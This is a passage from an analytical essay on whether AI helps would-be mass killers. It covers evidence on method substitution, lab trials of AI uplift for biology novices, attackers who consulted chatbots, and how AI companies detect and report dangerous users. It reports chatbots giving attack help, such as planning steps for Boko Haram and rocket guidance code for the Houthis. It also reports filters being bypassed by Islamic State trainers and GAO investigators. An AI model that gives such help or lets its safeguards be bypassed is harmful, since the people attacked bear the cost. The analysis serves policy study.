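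| Pesticide bans, Sri Lanka, 2015 against the trend | 937 fewer deaths | 394 more | 42% |
| New method, men in England and Wales, 1919 to 1935 | 7.4 more per 100,000 | 0.9 fewer | 12% |
| New method, men in England and Wales, 1975 to 1992 | 3.7 more per 100,000 | 0.9 fewer | 24% |

None of these figures is precise, and the periods of spread are harder to interpret than the restrictions. The first such period included the Great Depression, which may have raised suicide rates on its own. A method can also spread because people hear about it, without becoming easier to obtain. But the offset is well below 100 per cent in every row, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who want to die always find a way.

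### Guns, magazines and waiting periods

Gun restrictions bear more directly on mass killing, but the evidence on them is weaker. In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Australia then banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns and bought back hundreds of thousands of guns. Simon Chapman and two colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2016 that Australia had 13 shootings that killed at least five victims from 1979 to 1996, and none from 1997 to May 2016.

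If such shootings had continued independently at the old rate, the chance of none in those 19 years would have been about one in a million. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but shootings that copy one another are not independent, and an end to the copying could have produced a long quiet spell. Chapman and his colleagues also checked whether people had switched to other methods, and found that suicides and homicides without guns had fallen even more than those with guns. This is evidence against switching, but it also means that something besides the gun law was reducing violent deaths, and they concluded that they couldn't credit the law with the overall fall in gun deaths. Australia has had mass shootings since, including the attack at Bondi Beach in December 2025.

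Some U.S. states ban large-capacity magazines, which let a gunman fire many rounds without reloading. Louis Klarevas and his colleagues compared states from 1990 to 2017 and found that shootings with at least six victims killed were more than twice as common in states without a ban. But states with bans differ from other states in many ways, and such shootings are so rare that a few can change the result.

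The research institute RAND spent a decade grading studies like these. *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) raised RAND's rating for magazine bans to "limited evidence" that the bans may reduce mass shootings and the resulting deaths. That grade is weak, below "moderate", but Rosanna Smart, one of the project's leaders, told *Governing* that no other policy had even limited evidence of reducing mass public shootings. RAND rates the evidence on assault weapon bans as inconclusive.

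NRA-ILA treats these ratings as a sign that the bans don't work, but RAND's *The Gun Laws That Work, and the Gun Laws That Don't* (2022) warns that a study that finds no significant effect was usually too weak to tell whether there was one. When RAND (2026) finished the project, it said many areas still lacked rigorous research.

A ban on large magazines doesn't stop a would-be killer from attacking, but it may reduce how many people he can shoot before someone stops him. Everytown Research, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, counted five times as many victims in mass shootings that involved an assault weapon or a large magazine as in those that didn't. Attackers who want more victims may choose such weapons, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the weapon from that of the intent.

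Waiting periods are a better test of whether intent lasts, because the buyer gets the same gun a few days later. RAND's Andrew Morral told Arnold Ventures that there was moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce total homicides. That total includes killings by every method, so it would not have fallen if buyers had killed with something else during the wait or with the gun once they got it. Some killings evidently depend on having a gun at a particular moment. But most homicides come out of quarrels and other crimes, and few involve anything like the year of preparation before the Las Vegas shooting.

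### Hijackers and drivers

Terrorists are the people most likely to substitute one method for another, since many of them plan, have colleagues and want a result that several methods could achieve. From January 1973, American airports screened all passengers with metal detectors. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler studied the effect in a 1993 paper using quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They modelled several kinds of attack together to detect whether a fall in one came with a rise in another. Hijackings fell after the detectors arrived, while other kinds of hostage-taking rose, as did assassinations.

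Their study counts incidents, so it doesn't show whether the switch led to more or fewer deaths. Other things also changed at about the same time. In February 1973, for example, the United States and Cuba agreed to punish or return hijackers, many of whom had been trying to reach Cuba. Still, the study is some of the best evidence that blocking one method can push organised attackers towards others, and it fits the professor's claim about mass killers better than anything in the suicide research does.

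Vehicle attacks may be a more recent example of substitution. In 2014 the Islamic State's spokesman told followers who couldn't get a bomb or a gun to use whatever they had, including a car. In July 2016 a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. An attack with a substitute can thus be deadlier than most attacks with the weapon it replaces, as Breivik also showed when he turned from bombs to guns. But the spread of vehicle attacks doesn't prove substitution, because some of the drivers might have done nothing if nobody had suggested using a car. In that case, the suggestion caused attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

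### A short crisis and a long project

The low rates of substitution in the suicide studies probably don't carry over to people planning biological attacks. A barrier or a safer gas supply mostly saves people whose wish to die would soon have passed. A biological attack takes months of work, and anyone still working on one after six months has a lasting wish to carry it out. If AI companies blocked that person, he might well turn to a bomb or a gun.

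Findings about suicide may apply better to killers who are suicidal, like the Germanwings co-pilot and many mass shooters. Such people might do nothing if they had to wait for months.

AI could remove some of that delay, and the effect depends heavily on how quickly the wish to kill fades. Suppose 1,000 people form a serious wish to kill on a vast scale, and each month half of those who still have it lose it. About 500 would still want to go ahead after one month, but on average only 0.24 after a year. Cutting the project from a year to a month would give about 2,000 times as many people the chance to finish. On Righetti's figures for persistence, the same cut would raise the number only twelvefold. Either way, the research on suicide becomes more relevant when the project is shorter, because more people whose wish is temporary could finish it.

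### What an attacker would switch to

The hospital figures from Sri Lanka apply better to mass killing than the substitution rates do, because they concern how deadly the method is. The pesticide bans saved many people who still tried to harm themselves, because what they used was less deadly. A mass killer who used a gun because he couldn't make a pathogen would kill a handful of people instead of perhaps millions.

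For this reason, the claim that killers always find a way is not very reassuring about AI, even if it is true. Mass shootings in the Violence Project's database killed about seven people each on average. If one attacker in about 140,000 successfully switched to a pathogen that killed a million people, expected deaths would double.

The claim that killers would get round any restriction is also hard to reconcile with the argument that they would ignore a new weapon because they copy earlier killers and prefer guns. Killers that flexible could also take up something deadlier when it becomes available. If they instead stick to what they know, AI may tempt few of them, but restricting their usual weapons should save lives. Someone could consistently hold that killers switch only when forced to, and the record of killers leaving everyday means such as cars and fire unused gives that view some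 support. But a few exceptions would make it unsafe to rely on, and new methods of suicide have spread while the old ones were still available.

How well a restriction on AI would work depends partly on how complete it is. Britain's gas became safer in every home. A refusal by one company's model is more like a barrier at a single site, because other models remain available. Too and colleagues suggest that people stopped at a well-known site may not know of another, or may have chosen that one for its meaning to them. Neither reason would stop someone in the middle of a long project from trying a different chatbot the same afternoon.

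## How far AI turns a wish to kill into the ability

A chatbot could help a would-be killer in three ways. It could supply knowledge, such as what a project involves and the order of its steps. It could troubleshoot by working out why a step failed and what to try next. It could also help with persistence by doing some of the work or keeping someone going who would otherwise give up. There is good evidence that AI gives novices knowledge, but the evidence on troubleshooting is mixed, and hardly anybody has studied persistence.

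### Novices who beat the experts on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked for up to 13 hours on computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, and some could use several of the leading AI models of mid-2025. Novices with AI did much better than those without it and beat experts on several tests, but they often did worse than an AI working alone.

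Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports scores on SecureBio's test of practical troubleshooting in virology. Leading experts averaged 22 per cent, novices with AI scored 28 per cent, and the latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent on their own. The models presumably outscored the novices partly because they were newer than the AI the novices used, but the novices also didn't make full use of the AI they had.

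Beginners are held back partly because they don't know what to ask. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot for such risks, found that it partly made up for this. "It was answering questions that I hadn’t thought to ask it," he told The New York Times, as quoted in SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded that such answers reflect public information and don't enable real-world harm. Relman had the training to judge the answers, which a novice would lack, and nobody tested whether the plans would work.

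### 153 beginners in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest trial of whether this knowledge carries over to a real laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each person worked alone on laboratory tasks that model making a virus. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks.

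*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions of the result by 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table compares their median forecasts with what happened.

| Share completing all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
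| Forecast by superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Forecast by virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Forecast by the whole sample | 27% | 12% |

The difference of one person could easily be due to chance, but so few people finished that the trial could also have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

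Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks in the trial, which they had not planned to do in advance. They estimate that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowers the chance of success, to 2.62. The AI users did tend to get further. A larger share of them completed the step in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the main result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

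Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, imagined in his epidemic model an AI that lets an extra 10 per cent of people with a science or engineering degree complete the laboratory work. With an effect that large, about 13 people in the trial's AI group would have finished instead of four. The AI models of mid-2025 therefore seem to have fallen well short of the AI he imagined and, if so, turned only a tiny share of their users into empowered actors.

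The trial was easier than a real project in that Active Site provided the laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the tasks, and didn't require anyone to combine them into a single process, a step Ouagrham-Gormley considers one of the main obstacles. It was harder in that participants could not study the tasks at home or ask another person for help, and had 156 hours in total, while a real attacker could take a year.

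### Bad advice or clumsy hands

The trial only partly supports the view that words can't replace the tacit knowledge people gain through practice. Growing human cells was expected to be hard for beginners, because people usually learn it from a mentor, but 55 per cent of the group without AI managed it, as did 69 per cent of the group with AI. The AI users who succeeded also did so about six days sooner.

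The AI did badly at DNA assembly, a task that was partly desk work. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reread the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the correct materials but only 12 completed the task, so most of the failures seemed to come from the lab work. The notebooks show that many of the 56 had asked for several sets of materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had a workable plan for their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41 per cent, about twice the rate implied by the original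 figures.

If all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because those who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. It also covers only one of the three core tasks. Still, it suggests that bad advice caused a good part of the problem, and better models can fix that. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most and handle badly written questions better.

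Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that security experts rely too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. Their essay and the reanalysis both come from SecureBio, whose staff have long argued that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than people think. But their point about bad advice comes from the notebooks and doesn't depend on who read them.

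Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of this size with 2026 models. Once they knew the result, the forecasters expected 7 per cent of the AI group to finish if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent if it were repeated in 2030. Their first forecasts were far too high, so they may have overcorrected.

Among people with access to AI, those who used it heavily were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells either. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video shows what the work should look like.

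### Persistence

The trial is weak evidence of how long would-be attackers would persist, because Active Site paid participants by the hour and gave them a bonus for completing the study. About 84 per cent came to at least 35 of the 39 sessions. By Righetti's rule of thumb, only about half of the would-be attackers who had already worked on a project for a month would still be working on it a month later.

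Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so AI doesn't seem to have made the work more bearable. Over the eight weeks, people with AI also became less confident that it was helping them. But more of them started the tasks than in the other group, and many people with little discipline presumably never get that far.

Help with persistence would matter most to the disturbed loner in Amodei's argument, who wants to kill but can't stick to anything. If only one such person in fifty would last long enough to finish a project, better advice would mainly help that one. An AI that somehow kept all fifty going would multiply the number who finished by fifty, far more than the factor of 2.62 at the top of the trial's interval.

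AI agents can already supply this kind of persistence for work done on a computer, since they don't get bored. For example, the terrorism researcher Antonia Juelich writes in Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, used Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code instead of a human engineer to write guidance software for a rocket.

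Biology is different because much of the work is physical. An agent can write the plan and revise it after each failure, but a person still has to return to the laboratory day after day. For now, agents therefore make up for a lack of persistence much more in hacking than in starting an epidemic. The laboratory robots that Olvera's experts expect could change that.

A chatbot might also help someone persist by making them feel that the project is going well. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, reports that some analysts worry chatbots make users less uncertain and more confident about the steps of an attack. If the advice is wrong, that confidence could keep a person working on something that will never succeed, as Aum did for years without AI.

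### What the developers and forecasters conclude

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. OpenAI has since rated its leading models "High" for biological risk as a precaution. In its 2026 system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, Anthropic treats the threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons as reached, but not the threshold for novel ones.

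These are the companies' judgements of their own products, not measurements of how many people could carry out an attack. A company could honestly say "We can't rule it out" whether it thought the chance was 1 per cent or 50 per cent. It may also play down a danger to protect sales, or emphasise it because a dangerous model sounds powerful.

Anthropic's distinction between known and novel weapons is also relevant to the difference between mass-casualty and omnicidal intent. A known disease could kill enough people to satisfy most mass murderers, but someone who wanted everybody dead would presumably need something worse. Anthropic thinks its models don't yet provide the help needed to make such a novel weapon.

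Before the forecasters knew the result of the trial, their median estimate was a 0.3 per cent chance that in 2028 people would cause an outbreak that killed at least 100,000 or did a trillion dollars of damage. The estimate includes laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a two-hundredfold range. After they learned the result, the median fell to 0.2 per cent.

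Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to estimate the risk if a later trial found that 25 per cent of novices finished with AI and only 5 per cent without it. The median estimate rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. If the whole risk rose in proportion to novices' skill, the estimate would have risen fivefold, to 1.5 per cent. The forecasters answered as if only about a third of the risk worked that way. The rest presumably comes from accidents, states and people who are already trained, and better laboratory skills would not get a novice past every other obstacle.

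### Attackers who consulted a chatbot

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old US Army special forces soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, having shot himself just before the explosion. Fortune (2025) reports that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and fireworks law. The Nightly's *Tesla Cybertruck bomber reportedly used generative AI including ChatGPT* reports that the Las Vegas sheriff, Kevin McMahill, said it was the first case he knew of in the United States in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a particular device.

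The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) reports that experts disagreed about how much the chatbot's role mattered. Livelsberger had served twice in Afghanistan and probably needed little instruction. He left notes calling the explosion a "wake up call" for the country. According to The Hindu's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel in Las Vegas* (2025), his writings indicated that he didn't intend to kill anyone else. The case shows that an attacker will use a chatbot for convenience, but it is poor evidence that AI can give someone the ability to kill if they lack it.

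The shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which killed two people and seriously injured five others, comes closer to the cases people worry about. The widow of one victim is suing OpenAI and alleges that the suspect, Phoenix Ikner, used ChatGPT over several months to plan the attack, including which weapons to use and when the campus would be busiest. The Decoder's *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT coached FSU shooter on gun operation* describes an alleged exchange about how many victims a shooting needs to get national attention, which suggests an interest in fame.

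Ikner has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI told CBS that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from many public sources and didn't encourage any crime (CBS News' *Lawsuit against OpenAI details ChatGPT's alleged role in FSU shooting*, 2026). It has also asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what Ikner was planning (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

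Even if every allegation is true, it would be hard to show that the chatbot changed the outcome. Many American gunmen have killed more people without AI, so the knowledge was already easy to find. The months of conversation are more worrying, because they may have given a person somewhere to keep developing the idea when he might otherwise have lost interest, or said something to a friend who reported him. Nobody has shown that this happened at Florida State. Before the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, OpenAI had banned the killer's account over possible violent activity, but the reports don't show that ChatGPT taught the killer anything needed for the attack.

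None of these people was trying to make a biological weapon, nor was the Palm Springs bomber, who also consulted an AI program. But MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* reports that Anthropic acknowledges people have asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens. Such questions are weak evidence of intent, since they could come from students, novelists or people testing the filters. The article also reports that quite a few scientists consider the current safeguards sufficient.

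### What Boko Haram got out of it

Armed groups provide better evidence that AI can change the result of an attack. Juelich interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. They told her that the group had been using the major chatbots since 2023 to improve its bombs, study failed attacks and keep its operations secret. Both factions set up AI units, and Islamic State trainers taught commanders how to bypass the safety filters, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

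Defectors in The Indian Express' *How terrorist groups are using AI to gain an edge in battle* say one group used AI to work out how to jump motorcycles over a trench that had stopped its fighters from reaching a military base. The fighters had seen motorcycles jump over gaps in a film, and a former commander said they asked a chatbot how to do it. It gave them steps, mechanics modified the motorcycles, and the riders practised. By their account, the group eventually made a successful attack.

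Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. The AI provided some of the knowledge, but the group also needed mechanics, motorcycles and many men willing to risk their lives on instructions that might be wrong. A loner with the same instructions would have had one attempt and, at that death rate, would probably have died in it. "Trial and error can kill you," another former commander told Juelich. "AI gives you accuracy." But the motorcycle training suggests that the group still needed a lot of trial and error.

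These are former members' recollections, and nobody has measured whether AI made Boko Haram's attacks deadlier overall. According to tportal's *Alati koje koristite svaki dan postali su oružje*, Google said Gemini's answers were not specific enough to enable real misuse, and Meta said the research mostly concerned older versions of its models. The companies still can't count on refusals to stop a determined group. On 18 November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that its investigators had got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

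Some former members of Boko Haram said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons. But its use of AI has remained conventional, even though for several years it has had the tools, the organisation and the willingness to kill. That fits the argument that most armed groups have little use for a plague, though the group may also have judged that it couldn't make one.

### Who gains most

On computer-based tests, novices gain the most from AI because they start with so little. But the one large laboratory trial found at most a modest gain for them.

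Trained people can do more than untrained people with the same AI answers. In a test that Anthropic reported in 2026, 33 biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a biological catastrophe. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though none of the plans was fully workable. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) claims that GPT-5 made a standard laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. But this is the company's own result, and efficiency at one step does not guarantee success at a whole project. Nobody seems to have run a randomized laboratory trial with trained biologists, although they are the people most experts worry about.

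Organised groups have the best-documented gains from AI in actual violence. They can divide up the work, test the advice and recover from failures, and they have the persistence that a loner lacks. Broekaret and Clarke, who study how jihadists use AI, think tools that make planning easier are also especially useful to people who attack in a group's name without belonging to it. That is plausible for attacks with a knife or a car, because there is little to learn and planning is a large part of the work.

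So far, AI seems to have helped least the loners who hate everybody, the people whose lack of ability has done the most to keep others safe. Armed groups mostly need living supporters, which restrains them, and trained biologists rarely want to kill anyone. The loner has neither restraint, but in mid-2025 a chatbot would probably have given him a faulty plan, and he would still have had to do all the physical work himself. Such faulty plans are already becoming less common.

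## Finding one dangerous person among millions

Attackers are hard to find because they are rare. When almost everyone is harmless, even a very accurate test will be wrong about most of the people it flags.

ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose that 120 of them, an invented figure, form a serious intent to cause a catastrophe in a given year. A detector that caught 99 per cent of those 120 and wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of everyone else would find about 119 of them, along with about 1.2 million harmless users, so only about one flagged person in 10,000 would be dangerous.

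The detector is still useful, because a flagged user is about a thousand times more likely to be dangerous than a random one. A company could afford to have people read every case. At ten minutes each, 1.2 million cases would take 200,000 hours, a year's work for a little over a hundred reviewers. But each reviewer would see only about one real plotter a year, and would have to recognise them among more than 10,000 harmless users, such as novelists, students and angry teenagers.

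Catching every plotter instead of 99 per cent of them would add just one person to the 119 caught. Reducing false alarms would help much more, but half of the alarms would be real only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than one harmless person in ten million.

### A second signal

A second test, applied only to the people the first one flagged, can clear some of those flagged by mistake. In the table, every test is assumed to catch 99 per cent of the plotters who reach it.

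| Tests a person must fail | Plotters found | Harmless people flagged | Share of flagged people who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 119 | 1.2 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two, with unrelated mistakes | 118 | 1,200 | 1 in 11 |
| Two, with related mistakes | 118 | 120,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

In the second row, the new test flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless people flagged by the first. In the third row, it flags 10 per cent of them, because the two tests often make errors for the same reasons. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that people discuss violence with ChatGPT in fictional, historical, political and personal ways. If a program that reads chats flags a thriller writer, one that reads search histories probably would too. A police record of threats would be a better second signal, since few thriller writers have one.

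Each added test also gives plotters another chance to go undetected. If each test caught half of the plotters it screened, only 30 of the 120 would be caught by both. All these figures assume that plotters reveal something to the chatbot, which those who know about the monitoring may avoid doing.

### Watching what people do

Many people talk about violence, but few take the unusual practical steps that some attacks require. Suppose an attack depends on a purchase that 10,000 people a year make for legitimate reasons, and 12 of the 120 plotters get far enough to attempt the purchase. The same detector, used only on these buyers, would find nearly all of the 12 and wrongly flag about ten other people. The supplier could instead ask all 10,000 customers who they are and why they want the product, without using a detector.

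This would miss the other 108 plotters, but they couldn't attack without making the purchase. A mistake would also do less harm, because the innocent buyer would face questions or a delayed order instead of a police raid. Bostrom suggests several measures of this kind, including better tracking of important materials and equipment, stricter customer checks by biotechnology suppliers, and background checks for staff in certain laboratories. He would also prefer that customers order DNA from a few closely monitored companies instead of buying their own machines to make it.

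Such checks work only if the attack requires a step that few other people take. Building Bostrom's bomb from glass, metal and a battery requires no such step, and neither does driving a car into a crowd. A biologist planning an attack would also look normal if they handled the relevant materials every day. If cheap equipment and AI tutors drew ten million people into amateur biology, the same detector would produce about 10,000 false alarms for the same 12 plotters.

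### The account OpenAI banned

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

OpenAI's vice-president of global policy explained why the company hadn't gone to the police in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had flagged the shooter's account and passed it to human reviewers. The company closed the account for breaking its rules but didn't find the "credible and imminent planning" that it then required before contacting the police. About a dozen employees had debated whether to call them, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited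 in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. British Columbia, which is suing the company, alleges that the reviewers considered the shooter a credible risk and recommended telling the authorities, but that OpenAI's leaders refused (Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

In CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), OpenAI explained its high threshold for reporting users to the police by saying that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and that reporting users raises privacy concerns. These concerns are reasonable when most flagged people are harmless.

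In this case the detector found the dangerous person, and the failure was in deciding what to do next. The attack came nearly eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may have been right that nothing was imminent. But a rule that allows intervention only when an attack is imminent will miss people at the start of a long project. It is especially unsuitable for biological weapons, which would take months to make.

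While OpenAI had the chats, the police had a second signal. They had visited the home several times over mental health concerns. They had also removed guns from it and later returned them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny*. Very few people can have had both a ChatGPT account banned over violence and guns removed from their home by police, so the two facts together would have been far more alarming than either alone.

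British Columbia's complaint claims that one phone call "could have prevented the tragedy", as quoted in Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. It could have, but the police already had grounds for concern and had returned the guns, so nobody can be sure that they would have acted differently. People also tend to overlook false alarms in hindsight, so judging the old threshold fairly would require knowing how many other people OpenAI banned for similar conversations and how many of them went on to hurt anyone.

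### Whether to tell the police

Tracy Vaillancourt, who studies youth violence at the University of Ottawa, called OpenAI's silence "a missed opportunity" but accepted that protecting users' privacy was difficult. The human rights lawyer Cynthia Khoo warned against turning AI companies into "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement" (The Straits Times). In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) would rather make companies more open about their decisions than have them report more users.

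O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had relaxed its criteria for reporting users some months before the letter, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and policing. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack to be reported, and under the new rules the company would have reported the banned account. She also disclosed that the killer had returned after the ban with a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released the killer's name.

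Solomon asked OpenAI in March to reconsider every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). His office said that by September the company had reviewed past cases and was in direct contact with the national police's cybercrime centre, but that it was too early to say that this was enough (Narcity, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police, but the company is still challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

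OpenAI reported more than 200 users to the police between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline. At that rate, it would make about 800 reports a year, or one for every 1.5 million weekly users. If reviewers in the invented example picked 800 of the 1.2 million flagged people at random, they would report a real plotter about once in 12 years. Real reviewers should do far better than chance, and OpenAI's reports cover ordinary violence as well as catastrophic plots. But the number of reports doesn't show how many were justified. OpenAI plans to publish a safety report on the second half of 2026 in early 2027, and another every six months after that (TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*).

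Some of OpenAI's newer rules don't require judging a user's intent. ChatGPT will withhold some practical information about weapons and security systems from teenagers even if they show no sign of violent intent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. For users of any age, it will give fewer details about the weapons used in past mass attacks. It will also avoid comparisons of harm that could make an attacker more notorious, which might discourage some imitators. Many harmless people will get less useful answers under these rules, but that harms them much less than a police visit would.

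### What each remedy would reduce

People who think the rarity of omnicidal intent will stop protecting the world have proposed remedies that go well beyond monitoring chatbots. Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safer. The table shows which factor of the expected harm each one mainly reduces.

| Remedy | What it mainly reduces |
|---|---|
| Restricting technology | The number of people able to attack |
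| Changing people's motives | The chance that an able person tries |
| Preventive policing | The chance that an attempt succeeds |
| Global governance | Nothing directly, but it extends the other remedies to every country |

Bostrom rejects a general halt to technological development, which he thinks would itself be a catastrophe. He prefers to slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that would reduce the harm from an attack, such as disease monitoring and air filtration. Even a short delay could help if defences arrived in the meantime. But he doubts that this approach would be enough where defence remains much harder than attack.

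Choosing which technologies to slow requires some idea of which ones are dangerous. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies and how they depend on each other, so that researchers can avoid the worst ones. He compares this to a mechanic repairing a car without knowing every part, but mechanics have seen many broken cars, and nobody has seen a technology that ends a civilization. A good map could also help an attacker find dangerous technologies, a problem Bostrom mentions with risk assessment in general.

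### A camera around every neck

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what preventive policing might require. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software classifies what they are doing, and officers look at anything suspicious. If the tags cost about $140 per person a year, the whole system would cost less than 1 per cent of world economic output.

False alarms wouldn't make the system unworkable. If the software wrongly flagged each of eight billion people once every ten years, it would raise about 2.2 million false alarms a day. At five minutes per check, about 23,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could handle them. The system would also monitor what people do, so it wouldn't have to guess their intentions from what they say.

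Bostrom predicts that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The detector at the start of this section would flag about 10,000 innocent people for each plotter, a hundred times as many. Using two tests with unrelated errors would reduce that to about ten, but a government that jailed everyone who failed both would still imprison 1,200 innocent people a year.

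Civil libertarians object that the people in charge may not remain well-meaning. Bostrom quotes a warning that a system of home cameras could operate lawfully for years and then give too much power to the wrong people. He calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism" and concedes that it could help despots put down rebellions and could make ordinary people afraid to say or do anything unusual. Waiting until the danger is obvious might leave too little time to build the system, so he suggests that governments could build it in advance and leave it mostly unused. Several independent bodies might have to agree before anyone could use it. He also argues that building it carefully in calm times might keep a worse system from being built in a panic.

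These safeguards would have to keep working under every future government. Many governments have abused surveillance, whereas an easy means of mass destruction may never exist. Bostrom argues only that the possibility of such a weapon strengthens the case for surveillance, not that the benefits outweigh the dangers.

If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, policing in most countries would not be enough, because the attacker could work in a country that refused to monitor its citizens. Bostrom therefore thinks that preventing such an attack would also require effective global governance. He doubts that states would agree to it in time, given how little nuclear disarmament they achieved during decades of obvious danger. A world government would also be risky, because no rival could oppose it if a harmful ideology took hold there.

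### Shrinking the residual

Bostrom expects attempts to change motives to achieve little once anybody can use the weapon. He thinks they could help more early on, when perhaps only people in a particular kind of laboratory can use it. At that stage, employers could screen applicants more closely, though screening didn't stop the Germanwings co-pilot.

Ćirković is more hopeful about deradicalization. He thinks totalitarian rule and ideologies produce a significant part of the apocalyptic residual, and he calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect" after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye, an astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade Earth.

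The novel illustrates the idea but isn't evidence for it, and Ćirković gives no count of real cases. Kaczynski, Breivik, Paddock and the Columbine killers all grew up in democracies. Aum fits better, because its leader isolated his followers and demanded total obedience, but he built that system himself in a free country. Totalitarianism may well create some people who want to destroy the world, but the known cases don't suggest that it creates most of them.

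Deradicalization programmes also face the screening problem, since they have to find people before they can change their minds. Ćirković's wider aim of limiting totalitarian movements avoids this problem because it doesn't require identifying future attackers.

He also warns of a vicious circle in which more surveillance leads to creeping totalitarianism, which radicalizes more people and so seems to justify still more surveillance. If surveillance stopped 90 per cent of attacks, attempts would have to grow tenfold to cancel the benefit, but if it stopped only 10 per cent, a rise of just over 11 per cent would be enough.

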